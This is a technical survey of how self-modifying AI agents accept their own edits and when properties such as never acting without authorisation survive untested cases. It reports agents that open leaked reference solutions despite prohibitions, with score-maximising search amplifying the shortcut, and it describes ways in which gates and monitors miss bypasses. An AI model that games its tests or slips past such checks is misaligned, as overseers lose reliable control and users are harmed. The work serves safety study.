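# Safe self-modification when validation does not cover every case

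## How a self-modifying system accepts its own edits

A self-modifying system is a program that can change what determines its own behaviour, such as its code, written instructions or learned parameters, and then continue running in the changed form. Most such systems today are agents, programs in which a large language model pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A coding agent might rewrite its file-editing tool, and an agent that answers questions about documents might rewrite its own instructions. Some changes help and others do damage, so designers usually add a check that each proposed change must pass before the system adopts it.

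An agent in use will encounter more documents, users and odd situations than anyone can test beforehand, so an edit that did well on the tests may still cause problems in an untested case. The theory of safe self-modification is about when people can still rely on accepted edits to preserve important properties, such as that the instructions do not contradict one another or that the agent never acts without permission.

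### The loop

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a neural network with its parameters and a scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The scaffold holds the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Self-modification is a change to the network or the scaffold that lasts beyond the current task. The temporary state of a task, such as a half-finished plan, belongs to neither part, and the agent discards it when the task ends.

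Write xₜ for the incumbent, the version in use at round t. A proposer suggests an edit, and applying the edit to the incumbent gives a candidate, yₜ. Next comes evidence, usually from running the candidate on test cases and often the incumbent too. The acceptance rule, or gate, turns that evidence into a decision V(xₜ, yₜ), which is 1 for "adopt" and 0 for "reject". Then:

xₜ₊₁ = yₜ if V(xₜ, yₜ) = 1, and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ otherwise.

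Whichever version the system keeps does the work from then on and is the starting point for the next edit, so a bad decision in one round carries over into all later ones.

*SYNAPSE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such edit. An agent answers questions about scanned documents using a skill, a text file of instructions. One instruction told it to return only the value requested and to omit units unless the question asked for them. When a document gave a turnover of "41,809.82 crores", the agent answered "41,809.82", which is too small by a factor of ten million. A second language model, the proposer, used other failures of the same kind to rewrite that one instruction so that the agent keeps a unit when it is part of the value on the page. The system would adopt the new skill if it passed more tests than the old one on a separate validation suite. It did, and the new skill answers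 the turnover question correctly.

The edit also introduced an error on a receipt that the incumbent had read correctly. The receipt gave a sum of money in words, and the candidate added a comma after "Pounds", which the scoring marked as wrong. The system had recorded this regression before the final decision and would have ranked an edit without one higher. It still adopted the candidate because the number of correct answers on the validation suite went up.

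A self-modifying system's edits may come from its own model or from a separate one, as they did here. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, contrast using a separate model with loops in which the agent's own model diagnoses its failures and patches its harness. They think such loops suit capable coding models better than small or specialised ones. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and examined who validates changes in each kind of system. People review every edit in some systems and none in others. In nearly all of the work, an automatic signal checks the edits while people audit the outcomes and control deployment.

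Systems that look alike from outside can also have quite different rules for accepting an edit. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, score both versions on hidden test cases and adopt the candidate if it scores at least b − δ, where b is the incumbent's score and δ is a small tolerance. This rule accepts candidates that are no better, or even slightly worse, because it is meant only to stop clear deterioration. Self-Harness, one of the systems in Shah and Kathrotia's overview, has a stricter rule that requires a gain on the training tasks and no regression on the validation tasks.

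### What a system can edit

An edit can change almost any part of an agent. In *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), coding agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 propose changes to a robot's control code, and the current code stays in place if a change fails its evaluation. The agents that Guo and colleagues study rewrite a file of rules for playing Atari games such as Breakout. The language model in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) revises the strategy guidance in its prompt, along with settings such as its step budget. Vestrum, a system for long scientific tasks that Shah and Kathrotia describe, edits its memory, which separates notes on the current task from experience that later tasks can reuse. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent improve its own file-editing tools. Edits can also change the learned policy, the way of choosing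 actions that a network's parameters encode. Ren and colleagues point to computer-use agents from 2025 that renew their training data, reward models (the networks that score their behaviour) and policies from one generation to the next.

Edits to the scaffold are typically quicker to make and easier to undo than updates to the parameters, and a person can read them line by line. A parameter update changes behaviour globally and can't be read this way. Both kinds of edit go through an acceptance step, however, and *Masked Erosion* (2026) makes the same observation about systems that rewrite code and systems that tune prompts.

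### Properties, and the cases that tests reach

A property is a statement that must hold of the system in every relevant case, meaning every situation the system may face in use. A validation suite is the set of cases on which someone tests a candidate before deciding whether to accept it. Coverage is the part of the relevant cases that the suite examines. For the document agent, the relevant cases are all the questions users might ask about all the documents they might supply, and any suite a laboratory can feasibly run covers only a tiny fraction of them.

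An invariant is a property that holds at the start and after every accepted edit. Proving one by induction requires showing that x₀ has the property and that, if an incumbent has it, so does any candidate the gate adopts in its place. Every later version then has it too. Nearly all the difficulty is in the step from incumbent to candidate, because that step must cover every relevant case and the gate tests only the cases in the suite.

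How hard the step is depends on which property people want to keep. Logical consistency is a property of a whole set of rules. The rules are consistent if they never require incompatible things in the same case or, for a formal theory, if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from them. Each rule can be sensible on its own while the set is inconsistent. Shah and Kathrotia describe how agents get into this state. An optimiser responds to each failure by appending a rule, and over many rounds the instruction file accumulates rules that contradict each other.

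A prohibition rules out some behaviour in every case, so a system that breaches it even once does not satisfy it. The usual example is that an agent must never take an action without authorisation. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies how edits to an agent's task program affect whether it follows this rule.

A minimum level of performance fits the definition of a property only loosely, because it concerns an average. It might require the system to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time in use. Failures are allowed, and an untested case matters only through its small effect on the average, so a fair sample of cases is good evidence of whether the system meets the minimum.

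Most gates measure performance, and a high score shows almost nothing about whether the system's rules are consistent. Suppose an instruction file says to leave out units, and a later edit adds that every sum of money must include its currency. The two rules never both apply to questions about dates and page numbers, so the system can get top marks on a suite full of such questions. Even when a question makes the rules conflict, the language model will follow one of them and may happen to pick the one that the answer key favours. The test would then miss the contradiction because it scores only the answer.

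Average scores are even worse at detecting broken prohibitions. An agent that complies in 9,999 of 10,000 cases has a near-perfect average but has still broken the prohibition. A breach can also raise the score. Shah and Kathrotia report that agents working in a command-line terminal open leaked reference solutions even when the prompt explicitly forbids it, and that a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate amplifies such shortcuts. On tasks like these, a jump in the score is, if anything, a reason to suspect a breach.

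An average can even hide losses in performance. According to *SAGE* (2026), a gate that checks only the total validation score accepts edits that sacrifice behaviour the agent had already mastered for gains elsewhere, as happened on a small scale with the receipt.

### Soundness and completeness

A gate can be judged by its soundness and completeness, both of which depend on what counts as a good edit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) uses a true score J, which represents what people actually want from the system and may not be computable by any program. A candidate y is good if J(y) > J(x), where x is the incumbent. The gate is sound if everything it accepts is good, so that V(x, y) = 1 implies J(y) > J(x). It is complete if it accepts everything good, so that J(y) > J(x) implies V(x, y) = 1. The same definitions work with other criteria. If "good" means that the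 candidate keeps a property the incumbent had, then soundness is exactly the induction step needed to show that the property is an invariant.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A gate that rejects every edit is sound because it never accepts a bad one, but the system then keeps whatever properties x₀ had and never improves, as if self-modification were switched off. A gate that accepts every edit is complete because it never rejects a good one, but it gives no protection against bad ones. Knowing that a gate is safe is therefore not very useful without also knowing how many good edits it accepts.

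Moser and colleagues prove that no fully automatic gate can be both sound and complete if candidates may be any programs. Suppose that a gate V always reaches a decision and has both properties. Take an incumbent x that outputs 0 on some input where the right output is 1. Let y be a program that runs V on the pair (x, y), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way.) If V accepts y, then y outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is unsound. If V rejects y, then y outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is incomplete. This worst-case result does not rule out useful gates in narrower settings, and it does not apply to a gate that consults a human.

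A time limit removes the contradiction. If success means producing the right output within T steps, and the proposer offers a finite list of candidates, the gate can run each candidate for T steps and check its output. A candidate that runs the gate internally can no longer finish in time, because the gate itself needs more than T steps. The gate is now sound and complete for success within T steps, but this can differ from success without a time limit.

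Moser and colleagues construct a case where a system's timed score rises while its true score falls. With ten tasks, for example, the first version solves all ten but too slowly for the time limit, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each edit makes the system fast on one task and makes it give up on another. After five edits, both scores are 5. Every edit passed the gate's criterion, and no one was trying to exploit it. The same caution applies to *Embodied Turing Machines*, which describes its accepted steps as never decreasing performance. Its rule compares success counts on validation episodes, so the guarantee covers only those counts.

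### From proofs to test results

Early theoretical work relied on proof to ensure that self-modification was sound. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, in *Gödel Machines*, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked when an agent will approve the construction of another agent very like itself. Löb's theorem was an obstacle because it limits how far a formal system can establish the reliability of its own proofs. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, described a class of environments in which certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors, and Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, considered how an agent can reason about successors far more intelligent than itself. More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*,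 studied self-trust in agents that maximise expected utility rather than relying on proof. Practical systems rely on testing. Earlier programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights for a useful change, whereas a language model can write a plausible edit in ordinary prose or Python, and running the result is far easier than proving a theorem about it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, replaces his proof requirement with benchmark results. *PACE* (2026) observes that systems of this generation all select changes by an empirical score, and that none treats acceptance as a statistical decision that allows for luck.

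## Failures of the acceptance rule and failures of test coverage

Tests can guarantee that a property survives every accepted edit without covering every relevant case, but they must cover every affected case, meaning every case in which the candidate can behave differently from the incumbent. If an edit to the document agent changes only how it reports sums of money, questions about dates need no new test, because the candidate treats them exactly as the incumbent did.

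### The result and its proof

Take a property that people can judge one case at a time, such as never acting without authorisation. A version has the property if everything it might do in each relevant case is acceptable. The word "might" matters because a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. Now assume that:

- the initial version x₀ has the property;
- whenever a test reports a pass, the candidate's behaviour in that case really is acceptable;
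- the gate rejects any candidate that fails a test on the property;
- the version that passes the tests is the version that then runs;
- for every edit, the suite contains all the affected cases.

Every later version then has the property too, by induction. Suppose that xₜ has the property and the gate evaluates a candidate yₜ. If the gate rejects yₜ, the system keeps xₜ, so xₜ₊₁ has the property. If the gate adopts yₜ, then yₜ becomes xₜ₊₁, and its behaviour is acceptable in every relevant case. The suite contains every relevant case that the edit affects, and yₜ passed those tests. In the remaining relevant cases, yₜ behaves as xₜ did, which was acceptable by hypothesis.

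The conclusion also holds for untested cases, as long as no edit affects them. But someone has to know which cases an edit affects. An engineer may be able to work out a short list from the code if the edit changes one function in a program. A change to a prompt could affect every case, since the model processes the whole prompt each time.

Recent work on agents uses arguments of this form. *ProofEvolve* (2026) describes a system that searches for formal mathematical proofs and shows by induction that every step the system keeps has passed a proof checker. A rejected proposal leaves the system's state unchanged. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves in the same way that every state an agent can reach satisfies a declared set of invariants.

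*Kintsugi* (2026) has a more limited result for an agent that acts on an editable base of rules. An accepted edit never lowers the agent's success rate on a finite bank of protected episodes, but the paper makes no claim about episodes outside the bank. The bank can also change between edits. If round 6 uses different episodes from round 5, an edit in round 6 may lower the agent's success rate on round 5's episodes, so a guarantee over many edits requires the bank to keep its old episodes.

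### What goes wrong without each premise

If x₀ already violates the property, even a perfect gate can let the violation persist indefinitely, because it can keep accepting edits that leave the failing case unchanged. This is why the theorem in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* requires an initial state that satisfies the invariants. One of the authorisation experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* deliberately starts from 42 failing programs, so it tests repair rather than preservation.

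A faulty test reports a pass when the behaviour is unacceptable. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write new rules for itself after a failure, while a program outside the agent's control replays earlier sessions to decide which rules stay. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, they set the replay length limit as a number of agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages. Many replays therefore stopped before reaching the behaviour in question and couldn't show a breach that would have come later.

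The automatic judges also made the opposite mistake, marking the agent down for using the harness's own read-only tools. In one sample, they cited these calls as faults in 14 per cent of their explanations. Such errors can make the system reject good edits, but they do not endanger the property, because the induction depends only on passes being correct.

Randomness can produce a false pass even when the test is well made. A candidate that acts without permission in one run out of twenty will pass a single-run test 95 per cent of the time.

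One precaution is to check that a test can fail. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, pairs each formally checked invariant with deliberately broken models that the checker must reject. The main invariant is that no action occurs without a permission token. When Soni altered the model to let actions bypass this control, the checker found a four-step sequence leading to a violation, and it found a five-step sequence when the model allowed tokens to be reused.

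An acceptance failure occurs when the gate adopts an edit despite evidence against it. The document agent's new error on a receipt is an example if the property to be preserved is that the agent never fails a case it used to get right. The rule in *Kintsugi* could also allow such a failure because it compares average success over the protected bank, so a candidate can break one episode if it repairs another.

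Tolerances add up over many rounds. If a gate accepts any candidate that scores no more than one point below the incumbent, twenty accepted edits can lower the score by twenty points. An edit that lowers true accuracy can also pass the gate because of a lucky score on the validation set. *PACE* calls such an edit a "harmful commit".

Even an acceptance rule that sounds strict can let losses build up. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a gate that rejects an edit if even one previously solved task regresses, where a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If an agent's reliability on a task falls from 90 to 60 per cent, it will still succeed at least once in two attempts 84 per cent of the time, so the gate will usually miss the decline. In one run, no single edit violated the rule, but small losses accumulated as five edits of the same type passed, and the sixth brought a visible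 drop of 14.0 per cent.

The version that runs can differ from the one that was tested. *Kintsugi* gives the example of a stale cache, in which the program keeps using an old copy of the rules after an edit has changed the file. The tests then run the old rules, but the result is recorded for the edited ones. The *Kintsugi* verifier prevents this by reloading the rules before each test. Merging two edits that each passed separately also creates an untested version.

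A similar gap exists when people check a model of the system instead of the system itself. Soni verified the token invariant in all 291 reachable states of a small model, which covers the model completely but not the software. To connect the two, he replays records of the software's actions through the model, and the build fails if the model does not allow them. The model accepted a million synthetic records of legal behaviour and rejected one record of a bypass that he constructed by hand. The million acceptances show that the model is not too strict, but only the one bypass record tests for the danger, which is that the model is too lenient.

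A coverage failure occurs when an edit breaks the property in a case that no test exercises. *The Code Behind the Layout* (2026) studies AI agents that edit programs for laying out analog circuits. Many circuit configurations share one program, so an edit applies to all of them. Most edits that passed on the agent's target configuration also worked on sixteen hidden ones, but some broke another configuration. Testing only the target cannot show which edits will do this.

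This kind of damage is common enough to appear even in very small test suites. In the experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, the gate rejected 383 proposed rules because of replay. Of these, 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but made a protected case worse. The gate replayed at most two protected cases per round and did not choose them for their relevance to the new rule. Another 420 rules passed the same check, and some of them probably made cases worse that the gate never replayed.

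A claim of full coverage can be wrong if the list of things to cover is incomplete. *Matoi* (2026) tests a system that controls which changes agents may make to business records, using an inventory of the components that can write to those records. One inventory was marked complete but left out a component. The system labelled this configuration as covered, and an unauthorised change got through in each of 45 repetitions. All 45 repetitions involved the same omission, so they show that this failure is possible but not how often it happens.

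The induction also assumes that the tests check the property people care about and that conditions stay the same after the decision. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) makes the general point that any guarantee about self-modification is relative to a context that stays stable during the judgment.

A property is misstated when its tests check the wrong thing. For example, a suite might establish that an agent never deletes a file without permission, but still allow it to empty the file by overwriting it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that passing a check shows compliance only with the requirements the check represents, and these may leave out some that users have.

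They also describe how a harmless edit can become unsafe when the system later reuses stored information more widely or gives it more authority. Suppose an agent saves a note that its user approves all orders from a certain supplier. The note is correct for that user, and every test on that user's requests passes. If the operator later shares the agent's memory across a company, the same note can lead to purchases that nobody approved.

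### A worked example

Suppose a system must obey a prohibition in 1,000 relevant cases, and its current version does so in all of them. The validation suite contains 900 of these cases, and the acceptance rule is to adopt any edit that passes at least 99 per cent of the suite. Edit A breaks the prohibition in 3 tested cases, and edit B breaks it in 2 untested ones.

| Suite and rule | Edit A | Edit B |
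|---|---|---|
| 900 cases, at least 99% must pass | 897 of 900: adopted | 900 of 900: adopted |
| 900 cases, all must pass | 897 of 900: rejected | 900 of 900: adopted |
| 1,000 cases, at least 99% must pass | 997 of 1,000: adopted | 998 of 1,000: adopted |
| 1,000 cases, all must pass | 997 of 1,000: rejected | 998 of 1,000: rejected |

The original gate adopts both edits. Requiring a perfect score would reject A, whose three failures are already in the results, but not B, which already has a perfect score. Testing all 1,000 cases reveals B's two failures, but with 998 passes B still meets the 99 per cent threshold. Rejecting B requires both a suite that includes a case it breaks and a rule that rejects a candidate for failing that case.

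A rule that requires a perfect score would reject B if the suite also included the two cases B fails, because B would then pass 900 of 902. The suite does not need to grow to 1,000 cases.

In this example, full coverage can also prevent more damage than a perfect-score rule. The original gate could adopt a version that breaks the prohibition in as many as 109 cases (9 tested cases allowed by the tolerance and all 100 untested ones). A perfect-score rule alone lowers that maximum to 100, and full coverage alone lowers it to 10.

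### Replaying a failure

After a harmful edit gets through, people can often find out why by adding the violating case to the suite and rerunning the gate with the same rule. If the gate now rejects the edit, the original decision was a coverage failure and the rule needs no change. If the new test detects the breach but the gate still adopts the edit, the rule is also at fault. This is true of Edit B, which would still be adopted because it passes 900 of 902 tests, or 99.8 per cent.

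Sometimes the replayed test passes even though the violation happened. Adding more cases of the same kind will not help. The test may be faulty or check a misstated property, the failure may depend on chance or on conditions that the replay does not reproduce, or a different version may have been running. If the case was in the suite from the beginning, no case needs to be added, and the original test result shows whether to examine the acceptance rule or the test.

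The replay is informative only if it uses the same candidate, incumbent and rule as the original decision. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes a system that, before adopting an update, writes a single receipt recording the state before the update, the candidate, the replay cases, the score, the threshold and the revision of the software that made the decision. Without such a record, people investigating a failure months later may test a combination of versions that never existed.

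*Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) reports an experiment that works like this diagnostic. A frozen suite of twelve checks caught 5 of 10 deliberately introduced faults. The experimenters then added a new test situation for each aspect the suite had not covered, without changing the criteria for passing, and the suite caught all 10. The suite had therefore needed more situations, not stricter criteria. For three of the five missed faults, checking more properties in the old situations could not have helped. However, the larger suite was tested on the same faults that had exposed the gaps, so its perfect score doesn't predict how it would do on new ones.

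In other suites, the tests run the right code but check too little about the result. *Small but Mighty* (2026) compared a repository's tests with automatically generated ones on 470 revisions of a coding agent's own modules. The repository tests check that a module does its job, while the generated tests also check the exact form of details such as separators and default values. The two suites differed most on modules that interpret a language model's output or prepare the text it reads, where a changed separator can alter what the agent does next.

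### The fixed-suite theorem

The induction requires a gate that rejects every breach, but most gates accept some losses in exchange for larger gains. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves what a gate that makes such trade-offs can guarantee on a fixed suite.

Their suite has a set F of failure tasks, where the aim is improvement, and a set R of retained tasks, where the aim is to keep existing performance. Neither set includes the failures that the agent used to generate the edit. Let V(x, t) be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that version x earns over repeated runs of task t. For an incumbent x and a candidate y, define:

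L = the average over F of V(y, t) − V(x, t)

D = the average over R of |V(y, t) − V(x, t)|

L is the gain on the failure tasks, and D is the size of the change on the retained tasks, whether up or down. Let w be the fraction of the suite that consists of failure tasks, and let J_S be a version's average reward over the suite. Then:

J_S(y) − J_S(x) ≥ wL − (1 − w)D

This follows because the change in the suite average equals w times the average change on F plus (1 − w) times the average change on R. The average change on R is at least −D, which is its value if every change there is a loss.

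A gate has only estimates of L and D, because it can run each agent only a limited number of times. Suppose the estimates are within ε_L and ε_D of the true values, and the gate adopts a candidate if its estimated L is at least τ and its estimated D is at most δ. Every candidate it adopts then has a higher true average on the suite than the incumbent, provided that:

τ > ε_L + ((1 − w)/w)(δ + ε_D)

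For example, suppose the suite has 40 failure tasks and 60 retained tasks, so w = 0.4. With δ = 0.05 and both errors at 0.02, the threshold τ must be above 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.07 = 0.125. A gate with τ = 0.15 guarantees that the suite average rises by at least 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01.

This guarantee covers only the average, so individual tasks can still get much worse. If 3 of the 60 retained tasks go from certain success to certain failure and the others stay the same, D is 0.05, which the gate allows. The theorem can therefore be used to maintain a minimum level of average performance, but it cannot ensure that the system never violates a prohibition.

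Every quantity in the formula also refers to tasks in the suite. The errors ε_L and ε_D come from randomness in the agents' runs on those tasks, so more runs make the estimates more precise but provide no information about other tasks. A candidate could fail every task outside the suite and still meet the condition. The suite's designer chooses w, which may not match how often the system fails in use.

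Extending the guarantee to other tasks requires further assumptions about where the test tasks come from. Cai and colleagues give a separate theorem that covers all the tasks users bring. It requires a sample of those tasks, an estimate of how often the incumbent fails on them, and wider error margins to account for sampling error. The probability of adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent then stays below a stated bound. The gate needs new reference data after each adoption, and if users' tasks change over time, the guaranteed gain shrinks by an amount that depends on how much they change.

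This stronger theorem is still about average reward, so a gate that follows it could adopt an edit like B.

There are four main ways to deal with the cases that no test reaches:

- Show that the edit cannot affect them, so that the candidate keeps whatever good behaviour the incumbent had there.
- Prove that the property holds in them, by reasoning from the code or rules instead of running examples.
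- Use a sample of cases to bound the probability that the gate adopts a bad edit. This leaves some chance of error, which may be acceptable for a performance target but not for a prohibition.
- Guard the system while it runs, by blocking a forbidden action at the moment the agent attempts it or by returning to an earlier version. This can limit the harm from a bad edit that the gate has already adopted.

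## Which cases an edit can affect, and how accepted edits conflict

The induction over accepted edits requires testing only the cases an edit affects, so reliably identifying those cases can avoid most of the testing. Software engineers have long had to decide what to retest after a change. Their methods work well for edits to an agent's code, but much less well for edits to a language model's instructions.

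### Following an edit through a program

Dependence analysis traces how one part of a program can influence another. A statement has a data dependence on another statement if it uses a value the other computes, and it has a control dependence on a condition that decides whether it runs. Following these dependences forward from an edited statement finds everything the edit could affect. Suppose the document agent has one function that formats sums of money and another that formats dates. If no chain of dependences leads from the money function to the date function, in either the old or the new version, then an edit to the money function cannot change how the agent formats any date, including dates that were never tested.

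The argument holds only if the analysis finds every link. It can miss one that runs through something outside the code, such as a file that one function writes and another reads. In an agent, the most important link of this kind runs through the language model. Once an edited tool's output enters the prompt, it can influence everything the agent does afterwards, and analysing the code doesn't reveal how.

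*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) gives an algorithm for choosing which tests to repeat after an edit. The algorithm represents each version of the program as a control flow graph, in which the nodes are statements and the edges show which statement can run after which. It also uses a record of the edges that each test followed in the old version. It goes through the two graphs together from the start, and wherever the next statement differs, it selects every test that followed the edge leading to that statement in the old version.

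Their example is a procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file with a negative number, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. Only the test with the negative number reaches the statement that reports the error. If an edit changes only that statement, the algorithm selects that test and skips the other two.

A selection of tests is safe if it includes every existing test that can expose a fault in the new version. Rothermel and Harrold prove that their method is safe, assuming that every test finished with the right output on the old version and that no test is obsolete, meaning that its input or expected output is no longer valid. Li and colleagues explain that the reasoning also relies on a deterministic program and on controlled testing, in which only the code differs between the two runs. Under these conditions, a test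 that never reaches changed code behaves exactly as before. A test that looks up today's exchange rate might not, because the rate can change between runs.

Test selection makes a suite faster to run without extending its coverage, and the word "safe" refers only to the existing tests. If an edit breaks the handling of leap years and no test contains a leap year, a safe selection will not reveal the fault.

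### Proving that two versions are equivalent

A test that reaches changed code may still give the same result, for example because the edit only made a function faster. Regression verification is the attempt to prove that two similar versions of a program are equivalent. Godlin and Strichman argue in *Regression verification* that this can be easier than proving the new version correct, because the problem splits naturally into smaller ones and an automatically obtained invariant is enough to handle loops and recursive functions in most practical cases. The old version also serves as the reference, so nobody has to specify what the program should do. Strichman and Godlin pointed out in an early proposal for the method that describing what a piece of code should do is often as hard as writing it.

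A Microsoft summary of one of Strichman's talks describes a method that splits the problem by pairing each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and trying to prove the pair equivalent. If the proof succeeds, the method can treat both as the same unknown function wherever other functions call them, so later proofs can ignore the code inside them.

An engineer who wants to change only how the agent formats money could use this method to prove that the date and page-number functions still give the same outputs, then focus testing on everything else. Where the proof succeeds, the candidate keeps every property of the old outputs, including their mistakes and any properties that nobody has written down.

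Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so no tool can give an answer for every pair of programs. The usual definition also allows some serious changes. *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) uses partial equivalence, which requires equal outputs on equal inputs only for runs that finish, so an edit can satisfy it even if it makes the program loop forever on some input. If the program is a permission check, the consequences depend on whether the agent waits for the answer before it acts.

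Randomness also makes equivalence harder to define. Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) observe that a program whose output can vary on the same input is not even equivalent to itself under the standard definition. They were studying multithreaded programs, whose output can vary with thread scheduling, but the output of a language model that samples its answers can also vary. For such systems, equivalence has to mean that both versions have the same set of possible outputs, or produce each output with the same probability.

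### Selecting tests for a file of instructions

Li and colleagues adapt test selection to skill files in SYNAPSE, the system that rewrote the document agent's instruction about units. A compiler with fixed rules picks out the operations, conditions and references to data that it recognises in the text. It then links two instructions as neighbours if they contain adjacent steps, if one states a condition that governs the other, or if one supplies data that the other uses. On every test, the agent reports which instructions it used.

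After a patch, SYNAPSE reruns only the tests on which the agent reported using an edited instruction or one of its neighbours, plus any tests the proposer names. Li and colleagues prove that skipping the rest is safe if the agent is "one-hop local" for the patch, meaning that the patch can change a test's probability of passing only if it edits an instruction the agent reported using on that test, or a neighbour of such an instruction.

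SYNAPSE selects every test on which the agent reported using an edited instruction or a neighbour of one. If a test is skipped, the patch therefore edited none of the instructions used on it and, because being neighbours is mutual, none of their neighbours. One-hop locality then implies that the test's probability of passing is unchanged.

A simpler method would rerun only the tests on which the agent reported using an edited instruction. It is safe under the stronger assumption that an edit has no effect on any other test. The receipt that the document agent got wrong after its edit is evidence against this assumption. On that test, the agent had reported using a neighbour of the edited instruction, about choosing between similar strings, but not the edited instruction itself, and its answer still changed. The edit may have acted through the neighbour, but the agent's report could also have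 been incomplete, or the answer could have varied by chance. In two recorded runs, the links between neighbours added tests to the rerun for 23 of 37 patches.

One-hop locality is much less certain for a skill file than for an ordinary program, because the model reads the whole file on every task. A new sentence about units could change how the model answers a question about dates, even if it reports using only the instructions about dates. The model also generates that report, so the report may be wrong.

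Li and colleagues did not measure how accurate the reports are or how often locality fails. They suggest rerunning all the repair tests, which guide the search for patches, on a sample of patches. SYNAPSE already produces some of the necessary data because it runs each newly accepted skill on every repair test before starting another iteration. Researchers could check whether the results changed on tests that it had skipped, but they would need repeated runs to separate real effects from chance.

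Even if the assumption holds, the result covers only whether the agent passes the repair tests. It gives no assurance about a new question from a user, for which there is no report of the instructions used. SYNAPSE does guarantee, without any assumption about the model, that an accepted patch leaves the wording of every untargeted instruction unchanged. But the model can still follow an unchanged instruction differently when the text around it changes.

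### Rules that conflict only in combination

Edits that pass their checks one at a time can contradict each other once they are all in force. Consider four statements:

- a
- if a then b
- if b then c
- if a then not c

They can't all be true. The first three together imply c, while a and the last statement together imply that c is false. Yet any three of them are consistent:

| Statement removed | Values that make the other three true |
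|---|---|
| a | a, b and c all false |
| if a then b | a true, b and c false |
| if b then c | a and b true, c false |
| if a then not c | a, b and c all true |

Suppose the document agent works on a company's accounts and gradually acquires four rules. It must treat every figure as a sum of money, give the currency of every sum, write currencies as words, and use no words in an answer that is a sum of money. Someone might have added the last rule so that a spreadsheet could read the answers. Each rule is reasonable, and the agent could follow any three of them, but not all four.

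A file of rules can be contradictory as a whole even when every pair and every triple of rules in it is consistent. Adding the last rule involved creates the contradiction, and a gate will miss it if it compares that rule only with each existing rule or each pair of existing rules. A file of 50 rules contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Checking every group of four would add another 230,300 checks and would still miss contradictions that involve five or more rules.

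In ordinary software, failures tend to involve only a few conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failure reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none needed more than six. This is a good reason to test small combinations of inputs and settings, but it is weaker evidence about prompts, because the model reads many rules together and could respond to all of them.

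### When a solver can check the whole set

If a set of rules is logically consistent, every group of rules within it is too, so one check of the full set can establish consistency without checking each group. A satisfiability solver does this by looking for true-or-false values that satisfy all the rules at once. If it finds such values, the rules are consistent. If it shows that none exist, the rules contradict each other, and many solvers can also identify a small group of rules that causes the contradiction. The time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case, but a modern solver can easily handle 50 short rules of this kind.

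People still have to make the solver check the rules together with each kind of situation the agent may face. Suppose the file contains only the three conditional statements. They are consistent, because they are all true if a is false. But if a means "this figure is a sum of money", the agent cannot obey all three when someone asks about money. The solver detects this conflict only if a is added as a fact.

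This approach works for rules that can be expressed with a finite number of yes-or-no facts. It also works for some richer languages, including linear inequalities, which can express spending limits. It is not guaranteed to work for rules about unlimited collections, such as "every order has an approver who did not place it". These rules belong to first-order logic, and no algorithm can correctly decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether the set is consistent. A solver may still be able to decide this for particular sets.

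Most agents' rules are written in ordinary prose, which someone must translate before a solver can use it. Li and colleagues note that instructions are hard to parse reliably, and their own compiler left the exception about units as plain text. A poor translation can hide a contradiction. If one rule mentions "turnover" and another "sums of money", the translation might treat them as unrelated, and the solver would miss the contradiction. Vague instructions are even harder to translate, because they can conflict by degrees. How much "be brief" conflicts with "explain your reasoning fully" depends on the question, and a true-or-false value cannot express that.

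### Side effects in the self-healing harness

A solver checks only what the rules require, and a language model may fail to follow even a consistent set of rules. Designers therefore usually look for side effects by running the agent. Tayebati and colleagues did this in 16 paired comparisons of an agent with and without their self-healing harness, using four language models on three families of tasks: working with apps, using a command line and serving customers.

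When the agent writes a rule after a failure, the rule applies provisionally while the harness evaluates it. When possible, the harness replays up to three sessions that contain the failure and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent did well on at least some measures. All measures run from 0 to 1. The harness keeps the rule if the target measure rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

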